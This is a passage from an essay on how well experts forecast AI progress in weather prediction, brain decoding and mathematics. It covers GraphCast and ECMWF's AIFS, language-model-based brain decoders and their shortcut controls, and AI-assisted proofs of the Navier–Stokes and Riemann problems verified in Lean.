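| Numbers describing one moment | 1,860 | 236 million | About 9 billion |
| Time step | 1 hour | 6 hours | About 9 minutes |
| Steps in a ten-day forecast | 240 | 40 | About 1,600 |

Engineers scaled the networks up by a factor of more than 100,000 in four years. Good forecasts also turned out to need less detail than physical models contain. The leading learned models of 2022 and 2023 did well with about 13 vertical levels and no explicit clouds. Durran and Weyn had already argued that physical models probably use more numbers than the atmosphere's predictable behaviour requires.

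Part of the complexity problem was that standard image networks require a flat, regular grid, while weather models use irregular grids on a sphere. In October 2020 Dueben wrote "Solution: ???" on a slide about this mismatch and added that graph neural networks might be the answer. Keisler and Google DeepMind both later used them. Like AlQuraishi with proteins, Dueben identified a promising technique but did not foresee how soon it would work.

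The limited amount of data is the most instructive obstacle because it was never removed. Chantry and colleagues had counted on the order of 10,000 days of usable observations and considered this one of the biggest challenges. GraphCast was trained on 39 years of data, or about 14,000 days. The specialists had estimated the amount of data correctly but misjudged whether it was enough.

A plausible reason is that these networks apply the same weights in many places. The same physics applies over Brazil and Japan, so one global map supplies thousands of local examples. The "curse of dimensionality" is much less severe for a network that learns how neighbouring patches of air affect each other than for one that must learn every possible state of the planet separately.

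**Fundamental breakthroughs.** Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Advances and prospects of deep learning for medium-range extreme weather forecasting*, quote Schultz's sentence and then list seven research groups that have since reported beating ECMWF's main forecast. Their account suggests that most of the methods needed already existed in February 2021. Graph neural networks dated from 2009, transformers from 2017 and their adaptation to images from 2020. Later researchers mostly combined these methods, adapted them to the globe and trained them at scale. Olivetti and Messori give much of the credit to large technology companies, which had the computing power and the machine learning experts.

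Schultz and colleagues had asked, though, whether a single network could replace the entire process, from raw observations to finished forecast. The models of 2022 did not attempt that, so the researchers have not yet been proved wrong on that point.

### GraphCast on 1,380 targets

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast, on weather from 2018, which was not in GraphCast's training data. They checked 69 combinations of variable and height, such as temperature about 1.5 km up, at 20 lead times from twelve hours to ten days, for a total of 1,380 targets.

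GraphCast had lower error than HRES on 90.3% of the targets, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, where errors had the least weight in GraphCast's training. Excluding the two highest atmospheric levels, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining 1,180 targets. ECMWF's review mistakenly gives "over 99%" for the whole comparison. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of forecast quality, GraphCast improved on HRES by around 7% to 14%.

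These figures need careful interpretation because squared error rewards vague forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on either town A or town B, with equal odds. A forecaster who picks town A has a total squared error of 0 half the time and 10² + 10² = 200 the other half, for an average of 100. Forecasting 5 mm for both towns always gives an error of 5² + 5² = 50, even though neither town will get 5 mm. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore produces blurry maps at long lead times, while the physical equations behind HRES keep its maps sharp.

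To check how much this mattered, Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave the lowest error. GraphCast still had lower error on 88.0% of the targets. They left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases.

ECMWF also tested the new models itself, because the papers describing them came from outside meteorology and had not yet been peer reviewed, and because ERA5 starting conditions can include more recent observations than a real forecaster would have. In early 2023 the centre began running the models every day from its own operational analysis and publishing the maps. It found that blurring and starting conditions explained some of the improvement but not most of the important gains in skill, which were still significant. This confirmation is unusually strong because the new models had outperformed ECMWF's own.

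### From testbed to daily use

In the 2025 review, to which Chantry and Dueben both contributed, ECMWF acknowledges that until 2022 it and other weather centres treated purely learned models as "a testbed and scientific playground" for new techniques, rather than as a serious alternative for real forecasts.

Dueben's view had changed by 2023. In that year's slides he wrote that a PhD student could now beat the world's best weather model with 2,000 lines of Python, while the physical model had taken a million lines of code and hundreds of person-years. He expected most weather predictions to come from learned models "within the next couple of years". That timeline may have been too short, since two years later he and Chantry still wrote that learned models "will become the default tool" for most applications.

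ECMWF began a machine learning project in the summer of 2023 and had a prototype of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) running by October. AIFS became operational in February 2025, six years before the date in the roadmap's vision. It beats the physical model on the vast majority of scores and notably improves forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks.

In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts from the same situation to show the range of possible weather. Its training uses a different measure of error, the continuous ranked probability score:

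CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most x, y is the value that occurs, and the bracket equals 1 when y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the value be at most x?", and the integral adds these scores over all thresholds. In the storm example, an ensemble that gives town A 10 mm in half its members and nothing in the other half scores 2.5, whether the town gets 10 mm or nothing. An ensemble that gives it 5 mm in every member scores 5 in either case. Lower scores are better, so this training favors ensembles whose members make sharp but differing forecasts over ensembles whose members all make the same vague one.

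In weather forecasting, better test results led to practical change faster than in many fields. Models are tested on forecast accuracy, which is also what users want, and forecasters could run the new models alongside the existing one without risk. Even so, about two years passed between GraphCast's publication and the first operational version of AIFS, and Dueben did not expect learned models to replace many meteorologists.

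### What still depends on physics

Meteorologists made much of this progress possible. ECMWF created ERA5 and contributed to WeatherBench, a public benchmark from 2020 that let outsiders compare their models. According to ECMWF, the 2022 papers approached the problem broadly as Dueben and Bauer had set it out. In 2019, Jonathan Weyn and Dale Durran, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, had shown that a network using only one variable could beat a simple physical model given the same information. So some people in the field took the full replacement of physical models seriously, but they were not writing the field's plans.

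Learned models still rely on physical ones. Dueben (2023) pointed out in *Machine learning to make Earth observations ever more important* that ERA5 combines observations with a physical model, and that a network cannot be better than its training data. Most learned models, including AIFS, also start each forecast from an analysis produced by a physical system. ECMWF expects to keep physical models for the foreseeable future because they offer a wider range of products and can serve as a backup during unprecedented events, such as a large volcanic eruption.

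Extreme weather is the best-known weakness. AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the physical model does, but its first version significantly underestimated their strength. Bonavita showed in 2024 that the relation between air pressure and wind speed in its cyclones was also less realistic. ECMWF describes an experiment in which University of Chicago researchers removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data. The model then could not produce storms of that strength.

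Record-breaking local weather is less of a problem for AI models if similar weather has occurred elsewhere. Before the Dubai floods of April 2024, experimental versions of AIFS predicted rainfall far above the range of the area's model climate, as did the physical ensemble. Every system still predicted too little rain. AI models also have regional weaknesses. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) identifies a seasonal weakness in southern Brazil and suggests further training on winter conditions outside the tropics.

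Data assimilation is the main part of forecasting where physical methods still lead. ECMWF has built a prototype, GraphDOP, that predicts future observations directly from current ones without any physical analysis. It works, but in 2025 it was less accurate than the physical system. Specialists again disagree about what comes next. Bonavita, who leads a data assimilation team at ECMWF, wrote in 2024 that a hybrid of physical knowledge and learning was the most likely outcome. A year later, Chantry and Dueben thought a fully learned system, from observations to finished forecast, was likely in the future. They left open whether GraphDOP was at the stage Keisler's model had reached in early 2022, or whether learned methods would fail to overtake physical data assimilation.

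## Brain decoding

Brain decoding means working out from a recording of brain activity what a person is hearing, seeing or trying to say. Since 2022, language models have helped researchers decode whole sentences from recordings made without surgery. The results surprised neuroscientists, including some who produced them. But hardly anyone had written down a forecast, so brain decoding is weaker evidence that experts underestimate foundation models than protein structure or weather is.

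### Signals inside and outside the skull

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, distinguish fast electrical and magnetic signals from slower changes in blood flow. Four recording methods matter here:

- Implanted electrodes pick up electrical activity in or on the brain itself. They give the clearest signal but require neurosurgery.
- Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.
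- Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the tiny magnetic fields that brain activity produces, using a helmet-like scanner that fills a room.
- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which increases where neurons have recently been active.

Continuous language is hard to decode from fMRI because blood flow responds slowly. In Wilson's podcast episode *Encoding and decoding semantic representations with Alexander Huth*, Huth, a neuroscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, explains that a single fMRI image can combine the responses to 20 or 30 words. MEG and EEG are fast enough to follow each word, but the signals are weak and blurred by the time they reach sensors outside the skull.

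### What neuroscientists expected

The most quotable evidence of surprise is a remark in van Deelen's *Researchers Report Decoding Thoughts from fMRI Data* that any cognitive neuroscientist asked twenty years earlier whether such decoding was doable "would have laughed". The remark is a recollection of other people's views, and recollection is the weakest grade of evidence. It also describes a time long before modern language models, so even if it is accurate, the same neuroscientists may have changed their minds well before the result.

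Other statements have similar problems. Jerry Tang, who led the Texas study, told reporters that brain data contained much more information "than we initially thought", according to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*. A 2026 Meta abstract describes accuracy "previously thought exclusive to surgical implants" but does not name anyone who thought so.

Some judgements do have a fixed date, although none includes a probability or a deadline. In the 2023 podcast, Wilson, a language neuroscientist, said that fMRI would "never" reveal individual speech sounds, and Huth agreed. That June, Edmund Lalor of the University of Rochester told Ramakrishnan (2023) that covert mind-reading was "very, very far away". An expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre in May was similar. These judgements have held up so far. The later systems that come closest to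 word-for-word accuracy use MEG, not fMRI, and need hours of recordings from willing participants.

Many neuroscientists might have been slow to see the advance coming because an early sign of it appeared at a machine learning conference. In 2018 Huth and his student Shailee Jain showed that a neural language model predicted brain responses to stories far better than models that treated each word separately, which Huth's group had spent about five years trying to improve without success. Huth says on the podcast that most neuroscientists don't read machine learning conference papers, and Wilson had not seen this one until he prepared for the interview.

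### Guessing the words and checking the guess

Tang, Amanda LeBel, Jain and Huth published their decoder in *Nature Neuroscience* in May 2023. They had tried to reverse the usual problem. An "encoding model" predicts how a brain will respond to given words, whereas a decoder has to recover the words from the response. Huth says that running the regression backwards works poorly, because it predicts features of the language separately and loses the relations between them. The team's decoder instead guesses words and checks each guess:

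1. Three participants each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, over more than a dozen sessions.
2. For each participant, the researchers built an encoding model. GPT, an early ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, turned the words and their context into numbers. A regression then learned how each part of that person's brain responded to those numbers.
3. The participant heard a new story, and a language model proposed word sequences that might match it.
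4. The encoding model predicted the brain response to each sequence. The program compared the predictions with the real recording, kept the best 20 to 100 sequences and extended them with further words.

Keeping many guesses alive, a method known as beam search, helps with the slowness of fMRI. A later image may show that a sequence in third place was right all along. The underlying idea is Bayes' rule:

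P(words | recording) ∝ P(recording | words) × P(words)

The encoding model supplies the first term on the right, and the language model supplies the second, which measures how plausible the words are as English.

In one test, a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". It changed "I" to "she" but kept the rough idea. Such decoders do badly on word error rate, which is the number of words that must be replaced, inserted or deleted to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the true text. Huth puts the rate at about 94%. The team therefore also scored similarity of meaning, on which a paraphrase can do well. A neuroscientist who had predicted that fMRI would never yield a transcript would still be right, but would have been wrong to rule out recovering the gist.

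The decoder also needed the participant's cooperation. It worked only for the person whose brain it was trained on, and participants could defeat it by naming animals or silently telling themselves a different story, as Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*. These failures are evidence that the decoder depended on brain activity, because a language model that was only inventing plausible stories would have performed the same whatever the participant was thinking about. According to UT Austin, Huth's group has since cut the training time far below 16 hours and hopes to help people with aphasia, who have lost some of their ability to use language.

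### Decoding typed sentences

*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) introduced Brain2Qwerty, a Meta system that decodes typed sentences from brain activity. Thirty-five healthy volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them during a MEG or EEG recording. One network examined half-second stretches of the signal, a transformer combined the evidence across the sentence, and a language model corrected the result. On average, 32% of characters were wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* that the version in *Nature Neuroscience* gives 29% for MEG.

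Brain2Qwerty v2 followed in June 2026. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of nine people for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The average word error rate was 39%, and the best participant's was 22%. The first version needed the exact time of every keystroke, but the second works from a continuous signal, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

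Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the recordings brought roughly the same gain. Forecasters can extrapolate this trend, although the evidence for it is limited to one task and nine people.

The practical effect is small so far. Most of the usable signal comes from the part of the brain that controls finger movements, and *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that many of the people who most need such a device cannot type. The system also produces no text until the user finishes typing. Implants are far ahead. Mass General Brigham describes two people with implants, one with advanced ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, who typed at home by attempting finger movements. One reached 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%.

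### How much comes from the language model

A language model can produce a fluent sentence from almost nothing, so fluent output is poor evidence that a decoder has extracted any information from the brain. For example, Brain2Qwerty v2 decoded "cars are not allowed on this road" as "had she not fallen down the stairs" for its worst participant. Its language model improved the word error rate but raised the character error rate from 28% to 31%.

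Without its language model, Brain2Qwerty v2's word error rate rises from 39% to 55%, but the network still gets many words right. If an older method based only on which letters tend to follow one another replaces the language model, the error rate is 43%. Most of the system's success therefore does not depend on a large language model.

Another check is to feed the decoder a signal that contains no brain activity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, found that pure noise scored 66.3% in a common test of sentence decoding, because the length of each recording revealed information about the sentence. When they cut all recordings to the same length and made sure that no speech segment appeared in both training and testing, the score for noise fell to about chance. Under these stricter conditions, they used a network to match each MEG recording to the speech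 the participant had been hearing, from 1,464 candidates. It chose correctly 44% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for guessing. No language model writes text in this test, so the result is strong evidence that MEG carries detailed information about speech. With EEG, the network performed near chance.

*Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) describes another Meta decoder, which used data from 723 participants in three languages. This decoder also had a shortcut available, because it could infer how long each word lasted. It took a three-second window of the recording for each word and processed all the windows in a sentence together. The windows overlapped, so the network could line up the shared parts and work out each word's duration. Duration alone narrows the choice of words, since some words, such as "the",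 are shorter than most.

In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) replaced the brain recordings with synthetic signals that overlapped in the same way. On the fifty most common words, the decoder scored 22.0% with the synthetic signals and 22.3% with real MEG. When the network handled each word separately, the decoder scored 5.8% with the synthetic signals and 9.5% with real MEG. A neuroscientist who had taken the 2025 result at face value would have overestimated progress. The same check suggested that timing explains little of the first Brain2Qwerty's performance.

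Jayalath and Parker Jones then built a simpler decoder without the shortcut. They tested it on short sentences a patient might need, such as requests for water, with a vocabulary of 92 words and five separate recordings of each word. Their controls separate the contributions of the brain and the language model unusually well:

| Information used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
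| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Language model with noise | 97.1% |
| Language model with shuffled brain data | 88.3% |
| Language model with the correct brain data | 36.6% |

Giving the language model noise or shuffled brain data works worse than giving it no brain data, because the wrong data steers it towards the wrong words. Combining the model with the correct brain data produces about half as many errors as using either alone, so both contribute.

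The test was still quite easy in some respects. The decoder was given the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence, and it decoded words one volunteer had heard, not private thoughts. It was also given a prompt describing the patient setting, and with a generic prompt the error rate rose to 55.2%.

Word decoding has continued to improve. In November, *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) reported a system that had the correct word among its top ten choices 64% of the time, about 17 percentage points more than an earlier model. Part of the gain came from correcting mistakes in how earlier software trained and tested the decoder. Meta has also built TRIBE v2, which, like the encoding model in Tang's system, predicts brain activity instead of decoding it.

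### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) directly compares domain experts with language models. It introduces BrainBench, a benchmark built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, neuroscientists wrote a second version that changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions, but kept the background and methods the same. Experts and models have to pick the real abstract from each pair.

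The 171 human experts chose correctly 63.4% of the time, and the language models averaged 81.4%. Guessing would give 50%. The human score rose to just 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item were counted.

The models did not answer in words. The researchers measured each version's perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text unsurprising:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

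A token is a word or part of a word, and its probability depends on the text before it. The version with lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

Luo and colleagues found no signs that the models had memorised the abstracts. A small model they trained from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items still beat the experts. When the models saw only the sentences that differed, their accuracy fell sharply, so they were also using the background and methods. But this may not require anything like a scientist's reasoning, since *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench.

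BrainBench is good evidence that language models can pick up patterns in a scientific literature that specialists miss. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the test is to choose between two finished abstracts, while a scientist planning an experiment has to think of the possible results. Researchers also write the background of a real abstract after they know what they found, so it may contain unintended hints about the result.

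BrainBench also doesn't show that neuroscientists underestimated AI, because the experts predicted experimental results, not the models' scores. Luo and colleagues suggested that disciplines that rely heavily on logical deduction, such as mathematics, might benefit less from their approach than sciences based on patterns. They were referring to models that judge which result is more likely, not systems that write proofs.

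## Mathematics

Many more people made written forecasts about AI in mathematics than in brain decoding, and AI has progressed faster than predicted in most of those that have come due. But AI specialists and general forecasters made nearly all the numerical forecasts, so their errors are weak evidence about mathematicians. Mathematicians' own expectations are recorded mainly in quotations, although one mathematician bet money on his.

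### The olympiad and FrontierMath

Of the four AI benchmark results so far from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, olympiad gold was the biggest surprise to both superforecasters, who gave it a 2.3% chance, and domain experts, who gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold standard in July 2025 (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved a perfect score that year (NDTV, *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, 2026).

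Olympiad problems are hard, but a gifted teenager can solve them in an afternoon with known techniques. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024 to test something closer to research, and the best models of the time solved about 2% of it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe it as hundreds of original, unpublished problems from across modern mathematics. Experts typically need hours or days for one, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. The problems come in tiers:

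| Tier | Background needed | Share of problems | Solved by OpenAI's o3-mini, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced undergraduate or olympiad | 25% | 15.6% |
| 2 | Serious graduate study | 50% | 6.8% |
| 3 | Research specialism in the area | 25% | 5.8% |

That works out to about 9% overall. By mid-April 2025 another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had reached 19%, and experts surveyed that year expected 75% by the end of 2030.

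Epoch AI then added a fourth tier of problems that take experts weeks or months. In the late summer of 2025, models solved less than 10% of them. Several forecasters took that as a reason to doubt that AI would soon solve a famous open problem, but AI solved one within about a year. The low score was a poor predictor, perhaps because it takes only one success to solve an open problem but hundreds to score well on a benchmark.

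### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. That summer the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the rest. They were computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, so they count as forecasters of AI and not as domain experts in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the spread of their answers, to which the table adds the Brier score of the median:

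| Deadline | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Score of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 0.16 |

On 8 September 2026, a week short of a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The announcement came before all three deadlines, so the three scores reflect a single miss. Superforecasters and members of the public had given much the same answers as the experts.

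The 10% is hard to interpret, and part of the error may have been about procedure. Clay's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize, and many panellists with low forecasts thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, whatever the technology could do. Somebody who expected an AI proof in 2026 could therefore still have answered 5%. Panellists also disagreed about how much help counts as substantial.

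Other low forecasts clearly reflected doubts about AI's capability. Some panellists wrote that AI could apply known techniques but could not do creative mathematics, or that it would need "entirely new architectures". Meteorologists had similarly argued in 2021 that learned weather models needed fundamental breakthroughs. Others cited the historical rate of one solved problem in 25 years. That rate is a sensible starting point when nothing has changed, but the question was whether AI had changed something.

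Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had predicted that his company, working with mathematicians, would solve one of the problems, later revealed to be Navier–Stokes, in twelve to eighteen months. His timescale was only a couple of months too short, although a rival company solved it first. One good forecast by an executive with a commercial interest doesn't show that he is a reliable forecaster, but the panellists who dismissed it as corporate talk did worse than those who took it seriously.

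A stricter question on the forecasting website Metaculus required an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. The median forecast, from only 17 people, was December 2035 (Metaculus, 2024).

Forecasts rose after the Navier–Stokes proof, but not enough. Superforecasters later gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, far above the historical rate of about 4% a year (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on 20 November.

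### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics suits learned systems because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians do this with Lean, a programming language precise enough to express definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved.

A reliable checker makes an unreliable prover useful. Suppose a model's attempts at a theorem succeed one time in a thousand, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

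1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is 63% for a thousand attempts and over 99.99% for ten thousand. Without a checker, the ten thousand attempts would leave about ten good proofs among 9,990 bad ones, and somebody would have to read them all. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that lacks an idea may lack it every time, but the advantage is still large.

The same check can supply a training signal. A model attempts many problems, the checker checks each proof, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful reasoning more likely, so no human has to write out the solutions first. One LEAP panellist doubted in 2025 that this would carry models past expert level, because somebody still has to create suitable problems and rewards. Rewards are slower to obtain in biology and medicine, where checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment, which takes weeks and can itself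 go wrong.

Lean checks a proof only against the statement someone typed in. If a definition is subtly wrong, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Formal proofs therefore still need human scrutiny, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

### How AI solved three open problems

The Navier–Stokes equations relate a fluid's motion to pressure, friction and outside forces. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether some quantity in a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can. In the company's example, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, its core shrinking as it spins faster.

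OpenAI heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from about 100 copies of the model to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and used millions of dollars of computing. The Navier-Stokes proof took 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it.

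Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any." A company that spends millions on an attempt presumably has some hope of success. But if he is right, even people with access to the unreleased model underestimated it.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that they had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had helped to improve its models. The dispute affects how much credit to give the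 88 hours of work. It matters less for the LEAP forecast, which also counted substantial assistance.

**The Riemann hypothesis.** In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

extended to complex numbers. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood cases, it equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a standard estimate, which is a very tight limit for numbers that look so irregular.

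Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, made with Claude, on 20 November 2026. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a description of months of repeated work in which an expert guided the model. Alpöge says he first directed the search at an easier setting, then moved it to another where he saw a chance to combine two ideas. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end. By contrast, most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt each.

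The proof exists only as about 17 million lines of Lean. Eight days before its release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any proof that arrives this way. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them within a day:

1. Is the formal statement the right one? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
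2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the theorems and found them identical.
4. Could it exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

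Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models soon reported problems in it, and mathematicians were still working through it days later. The longer proof that Alpöge had announced was unusual because people could be confident it was correct before anyone understood it.

The smooth Poincaré conjecture held that any space topologically equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces are topologically equivalent if a continuous map with a continuous inverse connects them. Smooth equivalence also requires the map and its inverse to be smooth. The function y = x³ is smooth and reversible, for example, but its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero, where its graph is vertical. To show that a space is a counterexample, known as an exotic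 sphere, mathematicians must rule out every possible smooth equivalence. They do this with an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two equivalent spaces.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026. The lead paper uses an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots. The Lean proof instead uses a count of "monopoles" to establish that at least one exotic sphere exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers' broader results, including the existence of infinitely many such spheres, are outside the Lean proof and still need review by specialists.

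The Khovanov argument follows a programme that human mathematicians started. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recognised in it the "lasagna modules" that Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined, and invited readers to use their own AIs to formalise it. As with proteins and weather, specialists had supplied an important ingredient without knowing how soon a machine would complete the work. The problem was not on Clay's list, so the argument does not settle any of the forecasts above.

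### What mathematicians expected

In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was "very far away" from being able to say anything serious about the Millennium problems. Fifteen months later, it was able to. A LEAP panellist quoted the remark in 2025 to justify a forecast, so nobody can have chosen it in hindsight for being wrong.

Daniel Litt, a number theorist and algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, was more specific. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750. If p is the probability that AI succeeds, Litt breaks even when

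250 × (1 − p) = 750 × p

so p = 25%. By offering these odds, he implied that the chance was below one in four. He also wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by then.

Litt conceded his five-year bet in August 2026, less than 18 months in and a few days after OpenAI announced ten new results by its Astra model. AI had not yet met the terms, but he expected it to very soon. It is also unclear whether the Riemann proof would have met them, since Alpöge guided the work. Litt's forecast had therefore not quite failed, but he had revised it substantially.

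In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026), a professor explains why he underestimated AI models. In 2025 they already knew an enormous amount of mathematics, but they were not doing the very good research that a person with that knowledge would have done. He concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of these turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' superhuman strengths made up for them. He had also imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

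Litt knew which skills he and his colleagues used to reach a result and, as is natural for an expert, treated them as requirements. Dueben had similarly judged learned weather models by the complexity of physical ones.

Terence Tao of UCLA said in a March 2026 interview that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Later that year he speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. He was off by 24 years, but he made the remark in passing and gave no probability, and Williams quoted it after the proof had appeared. Tao may have been right about what a proof required. Alpöge's description of two ideas working together sounds rather like a new connection, but the code is too long and rough for anyone to confirm that yet.

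Some mathematicians acted as if they expected faster progress. Alpöge and Buckmaster spent most of a year working with AI on some of the hardest problems in their field, and Buzzard had his questions ready before the Riemann proof arrived, but these actions aren't forecasts. djbinder writes that recent events have left most mathematicians "shocked and disoriented", but this account of their surprise was written afterwards. The statements with dates all err in the same direction, but they come from a handful of prominent people and can't establish what a typical mathematician thought in 2025.

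### The work that remains

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from a Lean certificate. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the proof's ideas will take years. Until somebody does that, number theorists have the answer to their most famous problem but few new methods to use elsewhere.

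The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) protested an upcoming Caltech event at which participants would use AI models to attack open problems. It argues that a mathematician's work includes not only proving theorems but also explaining methods at talks and conferences, training students, and taking care not to scoop colleagues who are close to a result. According to the letter, AI companies announce theorems and leave this other work, along with much of the checking, to academics whom they do not pay. The complaint about checking applies less to results that arrive with a Lean proof. Litt is more hopeful. He thinks only academic mathematicians can make use of the new results, and that a period of great growth could follow if universities and funders adapt.

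Both views assume that AI will take longer to learn to explain mathematics than to prove theorems. This may be right, since no proof checker can certify that an explanation is clear. But Litt's bet is a reason not to assume that models will continue to lack the skills they lack today.

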